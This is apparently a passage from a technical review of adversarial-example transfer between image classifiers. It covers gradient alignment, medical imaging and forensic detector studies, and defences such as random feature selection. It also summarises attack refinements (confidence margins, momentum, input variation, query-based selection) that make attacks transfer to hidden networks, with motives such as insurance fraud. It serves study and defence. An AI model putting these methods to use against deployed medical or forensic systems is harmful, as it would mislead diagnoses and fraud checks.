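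Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss of alignment to a shift in the training data. Adversarial examples are not typical images, so adding them moves the source's training data away from the target's. To test this, they shifted the data in four other ways, including blending pairs of images, cutting patches out and softening the labels. All four reduced gradient similarity and made transfer worse, and stronger alterations generally reduced similarity more.

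This experiment comes closest, of those described so far, to moving the source's training data away from the target's in stages. It supports the explanation that different data lead to different gradients, which in turn lower transfer. However, some of the shifts also made the source less smooth, so the loss of gradient alignment may not explain the whole drop in transfer. The shifts were also artificial changes to one set of images, and photographs from different cameras or hospitals may affect gradients in other ways.

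The results also qualify the advice of Demontis and colleagues to choose a strongly regularised source. Zhang and colleagues found that very strong adversarial training gives a smooth source whose attacks transfer badly. They got better results by combining a penalty on large input gradients with sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights that can change slightly with little effect on the loss. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* found that distorted or adversarial training data hardly affected success against commercial services, so effects that are clear in the laboratory may be small against such targets.

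### Changing the alignment itself

Gradient alignment and transfer would also be correlated if a third property, such as regularisation, caused both. A more direct test is to change the alignment and measure the effect on transfer. *Reducing Adversarial Example* (2019) did this by training pairs of models with a penalty on the cosine between their gradients. Adversarial examples that fooled one model then tended not to fool the other, which supports the paper's claim that alignment alone is a significant cause of transfer. However, the penalty may also have changed other properties of the models.

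Recent work still often infers alignment from the fact that attacks transfer. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) summarizes earlier explanations as forms of mismatch in the networks' internal geometry: gradients that do not behave linearly near the input, fragile features, and weak correlation between the features of different networks.

*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) finds that transfer depends mainly on how the source and target are related, and that which relationship matters varies with the attack. Sharing a backbone (the main body of the network) mattered more for one attack, while shared pre-training and training data mattered more for a version of the Carlini-Wagner attack. This agrees with the linear example, in which the same targets ranked in opposite orders under two attacks. But the study did not measure gradients, so alignment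 remains a hypothesis for explaining its results.

For networks trained on different collections of real images, the link between training data and gradients is still mostly inferred. Barni and colleagues measured transfer between detectors trained on RAISE and VISION, but not the angle between the detectors' gradients. Calculating that angle takes one backward pass through each network per image and doesn't require an attack. Comparing it with the angle between two detectors trained on the same collection would provide the baseline their forensic study lacked.

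## How well do attacks transfer between medical imaging networks?

Networks that read medical images are a plausible target because payments depend on diagnoses. For example, a clinic that charges for each treatment could alter an eye photograph so that an insurer's network detects a disease. *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Bortsova, González-Gonzalo et al., 2020) tests how well such attacks transfer when the attacker's network was trained on images from different patients. As a baseline, which the forensic study lacked, it includes pairs of networks with the same architecture and training images but different random starting weights.

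### The images and the attacks

The researchers used three public collections. The first contains 88,702 photographs of the retina, and the network predicts whether a patient has diabetic retinopathy (an eye disease caused by diabetes) serious enough for referral. The second contains 112,120 chest X-rays with labels for 14 conditions. The third contains 327,680 microscope images of small patches of lymph node, and the network predicts whether cancer has spread to the tissue in the centre.

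They kept 10% to 20% of each collection for testing and split the rest randomly into halves, keeping all of a patient's images in the same half. They always trained the target on the first half, and trained the source on the first half, the second half, or half of the second half. An attacker with the second half has no images of the target's training patients, but has images from the same collection with the same kind of labels. This mismatch is smaller than the one between the RAISE and VISION photographs, and probably smaller than the one between two hospitals.

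Both architectures, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121, are convolutional networks. The attacks were FGSM and a 20-step PGD, which is the same as I-FGSM because its published formula has no random start. Both attacks could change a pixel by at most 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1, or 2.55 grey levels, which is as much as one step of the stronger forensic attack.

The first authors chose this limit by eye, as the largest that still looked subtle in all three fields. They noticed the changes most easily in X-rays, but by the similarity index SSIM, where 1 means no difference, FGSM changed the eye photographs most (0.92), followed by the X-rays (0.95) and the tissue (0.99). No clinicians took part, so the limit is only a rough guide to what a doctor would overlook.

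### How to read an AUC

The experiment measured damage by the fall in the target's AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, instead of by an attack success rate. A medical network typically gives each image a score, and a higher score means that disease is more likely. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one:

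AUC = correctly ordered pairs / all pairs of one diseased and one healthy image

A perfect network has an AUC of 1, and random scores give 0.5. An AUC below 0.5 means that healthy images tend to score higher than diseased ones. An attack can cause this by lowering the scores of diseased images and raising those of healthy ones. An attack that only hid the disease would lower the AUC no further than 0.5.

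Suppose three diseased images score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three healthy ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The diseased image scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs of a diseased and a healthy image, so the AUC is 0.89. An attack changes the diseased scores to 0.55, 0.3 and 0.2 and the healthy ones to 0.7, 0.4 and 0.15. The diseased image now scores higher in only four pairs, so the AUC falls to 0.44.

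This attack halves the AUC, but if scores above 0.5 count as disease, the number of mislabelled images rises only from two to three. A fall in AUC therefore can't be converted into an attack success rate, and the medical results are not directly comparable with the forensic ones.

For the X-rays, the researchers averaged the AUC over the labels.

### The noise control

As a control, Bortsova and colleagues randomly shuffled the pixel values within each adversarial change. The shuffled noise has exactly the same mean change, largest change and PSNR as the attack, making it a better control than the Gaussian noise used in earlier medical studies.

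At the limit of 2.55 grey levels, shuffled noise had almost no effect. It lowered the average AUC from 0.86 to 0.85 on eye photographs and left it at 0.75 on X-rays and 0.87 on tissue, while the attacks lowered the average AUC to between 0.44 and 0.57. Noise had a larger effect only on eye photographs, when the changes exceeded the limit. At three times the limit, FGSM lowered the AUC to 0.33 and its shuffled version lowered it to 0.73, so general disturbance could explain about a quarter of the drop under FGSM.

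### What happens when the patients differ

The table shows the target's AUC, averaged over both attacks and both architectures. All these networks started from random weights. The percentages in brackets show how much of the attack's effect survives, compared with a source that has the same architecture and training images:

share surviving = (AUC without attack − AUC under this attack) / (AUC without attack − AUC under the baseline attack)

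| Source network | Eye photographs | Chest X-rays | Lymph-node tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Same architecture, same images | 0.44 (100%) | 0.48 (100%) | 0.41 (100%) |
| Same architecture, other half | 0.56 (71%) | 0.56 (70%) | 0.67 (43%) |
| Same architecture, half of the other half | 0.75 (26%) | 0.59 (59%) | 0.65 (48%) |
| Other architecture, same images | 0.55 (74%) | 0.64 (41%) | 0.71 (35%) |
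| Other architecture, other half | 0.66 (48%) | 0.65 (37%) | 0.74 (28%) |
| Other architecture, half of the other half | 0.80 (14%) | 0.69 (22%) | 0.71 (35%) |

Attacks weakened considerably but still worked when only the training patients differed. They kept about 70% of their effect on eye photographs and X-rays, and 43% on tissue. Bortsova and colleagues report in their discussion that AUC under attack rose by 30–40% for eye photographs and tissue, but their averages imply rises of 27% for eye photographs and 63% for tissue.

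On eye photographs, changing the architecture weakened attacks about as much as changing the patients did. In the other two fields, it weakened them more. On tissue, attacks kept 43% of their effect when the patients changed and 35% when the architecture changed. If these losses were independent, attacks would keep 15% after both changes, but they kept 28%, so a difference in patients seems to matter less once the architectures differ. On eye photographs, however, attacks kept 48% after both changes, close to the 53% expected if the losses were independent.

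The number of images an attacker has can matter more than whose images they are. For eye photographs, halving the source's training set from 39,028 to 19,514 images reduced the share of the attack's effect that survived transfer from 71% to 26%. In the digit experiment of Demontis and colleagues, by contrast, a source trained on a fifth of the attacker's images worked almost as well as one trained on all of them. Detecting retinal disease is harder to learn than telling an eight from a nine, so the eye-photograph source trained on fewer images may have been a poor classifier.

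On tissue, halving the source network's training data seemed to make no difference, but these figures may contain an error. The supplement reports identical results for the Inception-v3 source whether it was trained on the full second half of the data or on half of it, for both targets and both attacks. The researchers may have used one network twice or copied the numbers. The DenseNet-121 source gave slightly stronger attacks when trained on less data, with FGSM lowering the AUC of the DenseNet-121 target to 0.65 instead of 0.69.

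### Results for each network

The results differ greatly between the two architectures, which the averages don't show. The next table gives Bortsova and colleagues' results for each network when the source and target shared an architecture. The number before each arrow is the AUC under attacks from a source trained on the same images as the target, and the number after it is the AUC when the source was trained on the other half.

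| Images | Network | No attack | FGSM | Share surviving | PGD | Share surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye | Inception-v3 | 0.88 | 0.29 → 0.54 | 58% | 0.51 → 0.74 | 38% |
| Eye | DenseNet-121 | 0.84 | 0.45 → 0.45 | 100% | 0.53 → 0.51 | 106% |
| X-ray | Inception-v3 | 0.75 | 0.42 → 0.52 | 70% | 0.41 → 0.54 | 62% |
| X-ray | DenseNet-121 | 0.74 | 0.53 → 0.59 | 71% | 0.56 → 0.62 | 67% |
| Tissue | Inception-v3 | 0.84 | 0.47 → 0.62 | 59% | 0.44 → 0.66 | 45% |
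| Tissue | DenseNet-121 | 0.89 | 0.37 → 0.69 | 38% | 0.34 → 0.70 | 35% |

On eye photographs, DenseNet-121 was just as vulnerable when the source network was trained on images from other patients. The 71% average for eye photographs therefore combines a large drop in transfer for one architecture with no drop for the other. The DenseNet-121 result contradicts the main text's claim that different training data reduced transfer for both architectures and both attacks in every field.

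The test sets had 10,644 to 32,768 images, so the choice of test images should add little error. But the experiment had only one network for each combination of role, architecture and training set, so the DenseNet-121 result could be peculiar to one source network.

PGD kept a smaller share of its effect than FGSM in five of the six cases, although the gaps for DenseNet-121 could come from rounding. For Inception-v3, the gaps were 20 points on eye photographs, 8 on X-rays and 14 or 15 on tissue. PGD may transfer less well because its repeated steps fit the attack more closely to the source's gradients. But FGSM also makes a larger total change, because it moves almost every pixel by the full limit, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of iteration.

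### Pre-training on everyday photographs

Medical image collections are often small, so developers commonly start with a network already trained on ImageNet, or "pre-trained", and continue training it on medical images. Source and target networks may therefore share much of their training even if their medical images differ.

Bortsova and colleagues compared pre-trained networks with networks that started from random weights. In this test, all of them learned from the same half of the medical images. The table gives the target's AUC, first for a source with the same architecture and then for one with the other architecture:

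| Target starts from | Source starts from | Eye photographs | Chest X-rays | Lymph-node tissue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | No attack | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Random weights | No attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet | 0.00 / 0.24 | 0.31 / 0.50 | 0.61 / 0.75 |
| Random weights | Random weights | 0.44 / 0.55 | 0.48 / 0.64 | 0.41 / 0.71 |
| Random weights | ImageNet | 0.63 / 0.71 | 0.63 / 0.65 | 0.60 / 0.69 |
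| ImageNet | Random weights | 0.80 / 0.86 | 0.55 / 0.59 | 0.71 / 0.75 |

When both eye networks had the same architecture and pre-training, the attacks lowered the target's AUC from 0.94 to 0.00, meaning that almost every diseased eye scored lower than every healthy one. The attacker never used the target's weights and changed no pixel by more than 2.55 grey levels. Between networks that started from random weights, the same attacks lowered the AUC only to 0.44.

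The pre-trained eye network was vulnerable because the source network had the same pre-training. When the source started from random weights instead, the attack lowered the eye network's AUC only from 0.94 to 0.80.

Two networks with the same architecture can start from identical ImageNet weights, which may lead them to learn similar features. Shared weights can't fully explain why pre-training increases transfer, because it also did so between Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121, which can't share weights. The AUC for that pair fell from 0.55 to 0.24 with pre-training. Bortsova and colleagues suggest that pre-trained networks also keep some of the features they learned from ImageNet, which brings their decision boundaries closer together, but they did not measure the boundaries or the networks' gradient alignment.

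On tissue, pre-training had the opposite effect. Attacks between pre-trained networks of the same architecture lowered the AUC to 0.61, while attacks between networks that started from random weights lowered it to 0.41. Pre-training also did not make the tissue networks more accurate.

The researchers propose that networks keep more of what they learned from ImageNet in fields where it helps them more, and that this increases transfer. The results are consistent with this in that pre-training raised the AUC on unattacked images by 0.08 for eye photographs, 0.03 for X-rays and nothing for tissue, and it increased transfer most for eye photographs. But three fields are too few to establish a rule. The proposal also explains why transfer would not rise for tissue better than it explains why it fell.

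In the DUMB experiments, networks of the same architecture may have shared their starting weights. If they did, the eye results suggest that those experiments may understate the effect of different training data.

### Targets trained on few images

A hospital may have only a small private collection. To represent this, Bortsova and colleagues trained target networks on a tenth of the first half: 3,906 eye photographs, 3,989 X-rays or 14,892 tissue patches. The source networks learned from the whole of the second half, so the attacker had about ten times as many images but none from the target's patients. The table shows the target's AUC before and after the attack when both networks had the same architecture:

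| Both networks start from | Eye photographs | Chest X-rays | Lymph-node tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.88 → 0.13 | 0.69 → 0.58 | 0.79 → 0.73 |
| Random weights | 0.61 → 0.60 | 0.64 → 0.63 | 0.81 → 0.78 |

Attacks had almost no effect on the targets that started from random weights. For eye photographs, this is weak evidence of resistance because the network's AUC was 0.61, only slightly better than chance, so the attack had little performance to reduce. The X-ray network's AUC was not much higher, at 0.64.

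The tissue result is more informative because that network still worked fairly well, with an AUC of 0.81 before the attacks. Attacks lowered its AUC by 0.03, compared with 0.20 for a tissue target trained on the full first half of the data and attacked through sources trained on the same second half. Training on fewer images therefore seems to have made the target harder to attack through another network, but it also lowered the target's AUC without an attack by 0.06.

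The experiment doesn't show why. The target trained on less data may have learned different features, so the source's gradient pointed in the wrong direction, or its scores may have responded only weakly to any small change. Attacking that target with its own gradient would help distinguish these explanations, because the attack should work well in the first case and poorly in the second.

Pre-training removed most of this resistance on eye photographs, where the AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.13. The source network's architecture still mattered. Attacks from a pre-trained Inception-v3 lowered the AUC of a pre-trained DenseNet-121 only to about 0.60, whereas attacks from a DenseNet-121 lowered it to 0.16 with FGSM and 0.01 with PGD. The small eye network was accurate only with pre-training, so the version a hospital would want to use was also the easiest to fool.

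### Fragility under full access

Medical networks have a reputation for being unusually easy to fool, which comes partly from attacks with full access to the target. Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, attacked pre-trained ResNet-50 networks for eye photographs, chest X-rays and pictures of skin lesions. With changes of at most one grey level, accuracy fell as follows:

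| Images | No attack | FGSM | I-FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye | 91.03% | 1.15% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Chest X-ray | 93.99% | 1.90% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Skin | 87.62% | 29.98% | 0.21% | 0.43% |

On X-rays, I-FGSM with an even smaller limit of 0.3/255 reduced accuracy to 1.60% for two classes and 0.19% for four. If the limit applies to pixel values from 0 to 1, it equals 0.3 grey levels, so rounding to whole levels would erase the attack.

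Ma and colleagues compare these limits with the 8 or more grey levels that attacks on everyday photographs often need. That figure is for targeted attacks, which are harder, and this explains part of the difference. They also find that the loss rises much more steeply around medical images than around everyday ones. They attribute this mainly to the use of large networks, designed for complicated photographs, to learn comparatively simple medical patterns.

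A network that is vulnerable to a direct attack may be less vulnerable to a transferred one. Bortsova and colleagues found that transferred image changes generally became visible before they did severe damage, and they conclude that medical networks may not be especially easy to attack from outside. The exception was a pair of pre-trained eye networks, for which transferred attacks did almost as much damage as a direct attack could.

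### Other medical tests with shared training data

Bortsova and colleagues write that all earlier studies of attacks on hidden medical networks gave the attacker the target's training data. In one of these, a 2018 study by Paschali and colleagues, accuracy fell from above 87% to almost zero, according to Ma and colleagues. This drop is weak evidence of how well an attack would work if the attacker had only images from other patients.

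Two more recent studies also vary the architecture rather than the training data. In *Brain Tumor Classifiers Under Attack*, Deem, Goodman and colleagues (2026) used 4,023 brain MRI scans showing three kinds of tumour. They tested BrainNet, a modified ResNet-101; "dilated" versions of it, whose filters cover a wider area; and BrainNeXt, which processes each image along several parallel paths.

Transfer depended strongly on how similar the networks were. PGD attacks limited to about 7.7 grey levels reduced BrainNet's accuracy to as low as 58.36% when built on a dilated network, but left it above 88% when built on BrainNeXt networks. BrainNeXt also resisted attacks built on the other designs.

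BrainNet started from ImageNet weights. The dilated networks differ from it only in two added blocks and may have started from the same weights, so the brain study can't separate the effect of architecture from that of pre-training.

Image preparation also affected accuracy on attacked scans, which was lowest for networks trained on scans reduced from 512 to 160 pixels across, without the random flips and rotations that developers often add during training. These networks were still accurate on unaltered scans, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the weakness. The attacked set contained about 400 scans, a tenth of the collection, so an accuracy of 60% has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points.

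In *LatAtk*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to improve transfer by changing only the diseased part of an image. One network outlines the lesion, and a second, the generator, changes the image inside that outline. The generator learns to raise the source's loss, shift the source's attention away from the features that support the correct diagnosis, and preserve the image's fine texture.

The outline of a lesion doesn't depend on the source network, unlike the pixels JSMA chooses, and any network that has learned to recognise the disease will probably use that area. This could help a local change transfer, but the generator still learns from the source network how to change the pixels inside the outline.

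In two-class tests, LatAtk succeeded in an average of 89.00% of cases on eye photographs and 37.44% on skin images. It beat the other attacks by about 2 to 27 percentage points on eyes and about 1 to 22 on skin. All four architectures started from ImageNet weights, which could have helped every attack.

There are two further reasons to treat the LatAtk success rates with caution. The formula requires the source network, but not the target, to label the original image correctly, so it can count the target's existing mistakes as successes. The description also gives the limit on the change to the image as 0.01 in one place and 0.1 in another, and until this discrepancy is resolved, the results can't be compared with those of attacks at a known distortion.

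### A success rate of 81% without medical training

The highest recent transfer rates come from networks that never learned the medical tasks. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) tested seven attacks on seven networks, using tissue, skin, eye and chest X-ray images. Six of the attacks used one source network at a time, and their average success rates on other networks were between 80.5% and 81.4%.

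All the networks had ImageNet weights, and Curl and colleagues did not fine-tune them on medical images, so the networks had no basis for choosing the right medical class. Picking a class at random would be wrong 80% of the time on the eye images, which have five classes, 86% on the skin images, which have seven, and 89% on the tissue images, which have nine.

The researchers attacked the entire test set and defined success as the percentage of images that a network misclassified afterwards. They do not mention excluding images that the network had already misclassified before the attack, so an attack success rate of 81% could consist largely of errors that the attack did not cause.

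Several of their results fit this explanation. Between convolutional networks, the attack success rate rose only from 75.5% to 79.0% as the limit on pixel changes increased from 2 to 32 grey levels. One-step FGSM transferred about as well as attacks designed for transfer. On the chest X-rays, the transformer networks had a 100% error rate whether the attack was generated on the same network or a different one.

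Curl and colleagues interpret the flat curve as evidence that attack success depends little on how much the image is changed. But the curve would also be flat if the network already misclassified most images before the attack and these were counted as successes. Reporting the error rate on unaltered images would distinguish the two explanations.

A seventh attack combined the gradients of all the source networks in the same family of architectures and reached 92.3%. Those networks apparently included the one under attack. If so, the attack had direct access to the target's gradient, and the 92.3% isn't a transfer rate. None of these figures measures the effect of different medical training data, because none of the networks was trained on medical data.

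### When hospitals train a network together

In federated learning, several hospitals train a shared network without exchanging patients' images. Each hospital trains a copy on its own data and sends the updated weights to a server, which averages them and sends back the average. Because the hospitals' images may differ greatly, federated learning might seem a natural test of transfer between networks trained on different data.

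*Exploring adversarial attacks in federated learning for medical imaging* (Darzi, Dubost and colleagues, 2023) simulated three hospitals, one of them malicious, with different samples of brain scans or lymph-node tissue. The malicious hospital trained honestly, then used PGD to build images to fool the other hospitals' networks. With 20 steps, the average success rate over all the hospitals was 27.52% for one kind of brain tumour, 51.83% for another and 60.98% for lymph-node tissue. With 40 steps, the rates rose to 32.99%, 63.77% and 82.27%.

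But the attacker receives the shared weights in every round, so the other hospitals' networks aren't hidden as an insurer's private network would be. Repeated averaging also keeps the hospitals' networks similar despite the differences in their data. The results show the danger from a dishonest participant, but they don't show the danger from an outsider with other patients' images.

The success rate in this experiment is the share of images whose predicted label changed, so it can include images that the network labelled wrongly before the attack and correctly after it. This matters most for the second brain tumour result, where accuracy without an attack was only 61.84%. Darzi and colleagues also report "error transfer rates" between 74.89% and 90.67%, but do not define the measure. It may be the share of successful attacks on the attacker's own network that also fooled the others.

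### Is there a medical comparison of I-FGSM and JSMA?

None of these medical studies compares how well I-FGSM and JSMA transfer between networks trained on different patients. Bortsova and colleagues varied the training data but used only gradient attacks that change nearly every pixel. Paschali and colleagues trained the source and target networks on the same data, so their experiments can't provide this comparison, whichever attacks they included.

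Bortsova and colleagues have published their code and trained networks, so other researchers could add JSMA without training new networks. JSMA's search over pairs of pixels would be impractical on images as large as the eye photographs. But the eye and tissue tasks have only two classes, so an attack that uses probabilities could skip that search. Shuffled noise would also work as a control for JSMA, because it keeps the number of changed pixels and the size of each change.

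## Can low transfer be relied on as protection?

If attacks built on one network seldom fool another, a developer could try to protect a network by limiting what attackers know about it. Nowroozi and colleagues suggest this after their 2021 tests on network traffic, in which few attacks transferred. The research group behind Barni and colleagues' forensic experiments has pursued the same idea by keeping part of its detectors' design secret.

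Bortsova and colleagues give similar advice for medical imaging. They recommend that developers avoid relying only on standard components, such as pre-trained architectures and public datasets, and avoid disclosing design specifications. In their measurements, attacks generally weakened when the patients or the architecture differed, which supports this advice. They want developers to take these steps alongside other defences.

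Relying on low transfer is appealing partly because other defences are unreliable and tend to make networks less accurate. Bortsova and colleagues write that almost all proposed countermeasures work against only some attacks, or fail easily once the attacker knows about them. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, found that, among publicly available networks, 66 defended ones averaged 87.72% accuracy on unattacked CIFAR-10 images, compared with 94.02% for 12 ordinary ones. A private training set need not reduce accuracy if it is large enough.

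### Choosing features at random

A developer can also create a mismatch on purpose. In *Secure Detection of Image Manipulation by means of Random Feature Selection* (2018), Chen, Tondi and colleagues trained a detector on only a random subset of a large set of measurements computed from an image. An attacker who does not know the subset attacks a version that uses the whole set. A change that fools that version may not alter enough of the selected measurements to fool the real detector. Chen and colleagues proved, under simplifying assumptions, that random selection makes the detector much more secure with a negligible loss of accuracy.

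*Effectiveness of random deep feature selection for securing image manipulation detectors* (Barni, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to convolutional networks. The convolutional layers turn an image into numbers, called features, which the final layers combine into a decision. The defence keeps the convolutional layers, uses a secret key to select some of the features, and trains new final layers on those.

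They tested it on the two architectures from the earlier forensic study, using patches of 64 by 64 pixels from RAISE. The attacker had full access to the original network but did not know that the defence existed. For each number of features, the researchers repeated the experiment with 50 random selections. The table gives the results for BSnet, which has 1,728 features. "Clean" is the percentage of unattacked patches that the detector labelled correctly, and the other columns give the percentage of attacked patches that fooled it:

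| Features used | Resizing: clean | I-FGSM | PGD | Median filter: clean | I-FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,728 | 98.0 | 99.4 | 68.5 | 99.0 | 95.7 | 18.1 |
| 200 | 97.8 | 86.3 | 69.0 | 98.7 | 89.2 | 22.4 |
| 30 | 97.0 | 56.6 | 41.5 | 96.8 | 69.2 | 20.3 |
| 10 | 95.0 | 44.3 | 32.0 | 93.2 | 55.5 | 19.4 |
| 5 | 91.0 | 38.4 | 30.1 | 88.7 | 49.0 | 20.2 |

When the detector used ten features, I-FGSM's success rate fell by 55 percentage points for resizing and 40 for median filtering, while clean accuracy fell by 3.0 and 5.8 points. The deeper network, GCnet, lost much more clean accuracy on resizing. Its original version labelled 95.05% of clean patches correctly, compared with 78.6% for the detector with ten features.

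The defence therefore reduces transfer without stopping it. About half of the I-FGSM images still fooled a detector with ten features, although the weakened detector would have missed some of these patches even without an attack. The attacker tested was also a weak one. An attacker who knew about the defence, but not the key, could train many detectors on their own random selections of features and look for a change that fools most of them. Barni, Nowroozi and colleagues did not test this.

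In the first row of the table, the target uses all the features and differs from the source only in its final layers, which the researchers retrained on part of the original training set. This retraining alone limited PGD's success rate to 18.1% on median filtering, and random feature selection gave no further benefit. The researchers conclude that randomisation is unnecessary in such cases. But they tuned their attacks for low distortion, and the average PSNR was often above 60 dB, so the attacked images probably lay only just past the source's decision boundary.

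*Resisting Deep Learning Models Against Adversarial Attack Transferability via Feature Randomization* (2022) applies a related defence, in which the target's classifier uses randomly chosen features from the source network's last convolutional output. It reports success rates above 95% for most attacks on both shallow and deep networks, presumably before the defence is applied.

### Changing the architecture or retraining

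Nowroozi and colleagues tried two other defences on the few attacks that had transferred between their traffic networks. In one, they replaced the convolutional target with an LSTM (long short-term memory) network, which processes its input as a sequence. The success rate of JSMA with θ = 0.01 fell from 99.6% to 23.6%, and that of L-BFGS, an attack that searches for the smallest successful change to the input, fell from 63% to 0.1%. The attacker still used a convolutional source, so the test doesn't show what would happen if the attacker guessed the switch and trained an LSTM too.

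In the other defence, they retrained the target on adversarial examples from an attack that had transferred. They then tested it against the remaining attacks. For the network that classifies domain names, these were the success rates:

| Target retrained on | I-FGSM, ε = 0.01 | I-FGSM, ε = 0.001 | L-BFGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% | 63% |
| I-FGSM, ε = 0.01 | – | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| I-FGSM, ε = 0.001 | 0.0% | – | 0.1% |
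| L-BFGS | 2.0% | 0.1% | – |

The evidence for this large drop is thin. The original table labels these figures "test accuracy", which would mean that the defence had failed completely, but the surrounding text makes sense only if they are attack success rates. On device traffic, retraining on JSMA images may even have made the target more vulnerable to L-BFGS, which never fooled it before retraining but succeeded 20.1% of the time afterwards. The researchers also don't report the defended networks' accuracy on ordinary traffic, so we don't know whether either defence reduced it.

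### Pushing images past the boundary

An attacker can respond to a mismatch by making images that the source network misclassifies by a wide margin. Li, Tondi and colleagues did this by changing the rule that tells the attack when to stop. For a manipulated patch, let z₀ be the source network's logit for "original" and z₁ its logit for "manipulated". An ordinary minimal-distortion attack stops as soon as z₀ exceeds z₁. Theirs continues until

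z₀ − z₁ > c

where c is a confidence margin chosen by the attacker. If the attack can't reach the margin, it counts as a failure.

The researchers use logits because a large difference in logits can barely change the probability. With two classes, a margin of c gives the label "original" a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ᶜ). This is 0.88 for c = 2, but rounds to 1.0000 for both c = 12 and c = 13. The probability's gradient also nearly vanishes at these larger margins, as it did for JSMA against defensive distillation. They also considered running the attack until it reached a chosen PSNR, but found that more distortion did not always make the attack stronger.

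These are the results for I-FGSM on median-filter detectors:

| Source → target | Margin c | Success on target | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 → BSnet | 0 | 27.2% | 58.1 dB |
| VGG-16 → BSnet | 12 | 71.0% | 47.9 dB |
| VGG-16 → BSnet | 13 | 96.4% | 42.5 dB |
| BSnet → GCnet | 0 | 23.2% | 59.7 dB |
| BSnet → GCnet | 50 | 60.6% | 48.9 dB |
| BSnet → GCnet | 100 | 85.4% | 42.9 dB |

The margins can't be compared between sources because logit size depends on the network and the task. Other attacks improved just as much. From VGG-16 to BSnet, PGD rose from 5.4% to 94.6%, and the Carlini-Wagner attack rose from 8.4% to 91.2%.

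The attack with a margin fooled the target at least as often as the larger steps in the 2018 study, with less distortion. In that study, the stronger I-FGSM attack from BSnet to GCnet succeeded on 82.5% of median-filtered patches at 40.0 dB, a root mean square change of 2.55 grey levels. The attack with a margin of 100 succeeded on 85.4% with a change of about 1.8 levels. The researchers trained the networks separately for the two studies, so the difference in success may be chance.

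Detectors of image resizing were harder to fool. Transfer rose from at most 2% without a margin to between 52% and 84% with the largest margins, but the PSNR fell to about 30 dB, which corresponds to a root mean square change of about 8 grey levels. Barni and colleagues had already noticed visible artefacts at 40 dB. A forger might reject such an image if it had to deceive a person, but might accept it if it only had to get past an automatic filter. Random noise of the same size might also have produced some of the rise in transfer.

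A transfer rate near zero may not mean that a network is protected, as tests on the BSnet and GCnet resizing detectors show. In 2018, even the stronger I-FGSM attack transferred between them only 0.2% of the time. With a large enough margin, more than half of the attacked patches transferred. All the networks in these tests were trained on RAISE, so the figures measure transfer between models, not the effect of different training data. The 2018 results suggest that stronger attacks also transfer more often when the training photographs differ, except in resizing attacks from VISION to RAISE.

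### Momentum, varied inputs and several sources

Other methods combine many gradients to find changes that depend less on the source network. Directions specific to one image position or one network tend to cancel out, while shared directions add up.

Momentum combines the gradients from successive steps. Instead of following the latest gradient, the attack keeps a running total:

gₖ₊₁ = μ × gₖ + ∇ₓJ / ‖∇ₓJ‖₁

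Here μ sets how much of the old total to keep, and dividing by the sum of absolute values gives each new gradient equal weight. The attack then moves each pixel according to the sign of gₖ₊₁. If a pixel's gradient is positive for four steps and then briefly turns negative, the pixel will probably keep getting brighter.

Input variation calculates the gradient on altered copies of the image. The diverse inputs method, for example, randomly resizes and pads the image at each step. If a change works at only one size or position, the gradients from the other copies do little to reinforce it. An attacker can also average the outputs or losses of several source networks, which favours changes that fool all of them.

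Wang and colleagues compared these methods in their 2026 benchmark, with 1,000 photographs and a limit of 16 grey levels. The table gives success rates on three vision transformers that none of the attacks used as a source. The attacks used ResNet-50 as their source unless stated otherwise:

| Attack | ViT | PiT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 7.5% | 11.7% | 15.7% |
| I-FGSM with momentum | 14.5% | 22.5% | 28.1% |
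| Momentum and random resizing | 27.5% | 39.7% | 45.3% |
| Momentum and four convolutional sources | 32.2% | 52.6% | 65.3% |
| OPS | 90.6% | 95.3% | 96.3% |

OPS, the strongest attack in the benchmark, accumulates gradients over many combinations of image transformations and random perturbations. With the same source model, photographs and distortion limit, its success rate on ViT is twelve times that of I-FGSM. A developer who tested only I-FGSM would have badly underestimated the risk.

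Targeted attacks have improved too. In 2016, Liu and colleagues found that these attacks produced the chosen label on another network at most 4% of the time. In the 2026 benchmark, the best targeted attack on ViT succeeded 41.5% of the time, and the same attack reached 79.4% on Inception-v3. The attack took 300 steps and learned which image transformations to use.

These gains may not carry over to networks trained on different data, because all the networks in the benchmark classify ImageNet photographs. The gains also vary with the task. Li, Tondi and colleagues found that momentum hardly helped in image forensics, although they gave earlier gradients little weight (μ = 0.2). Random resizing did worse than a confidence margin at similar distortion. On median filtering, attacks transferred from BSnet to GCnet 77.0% of the time with random resizing (42.3 dB) and 85.4% with a confidence margin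 (42.9 dB). Against a detector of resizing, a one-step attack with random resizing fooled even the source network only 30.6% of the time, possibly because resizing the patch disturbs the traces that the detector uses.

### Attackers who can query the target

Low transfer offers little protection if the attacker can send images to the target and see its outputs. The attacker can then train a source network on labels the target assigns, as Papernot and colleagues did in 2016 against a commercial digit classifier. Other attacks use no source network and search for an adversarial image using only the target's scores or labels.

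Even a small number of queries can turn a low transfer rate into a reliable attack. If 5% of adversarial images transfer, an attacker who can test 100 of them should find about five that work, and can then use those in the real attack. Fenaux and colleagues consider query limits the main defense against query-based attacks. Such limits are easier to enforce on an online service than on software that a customer runs privately.

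### What is it worth to hide a defence?

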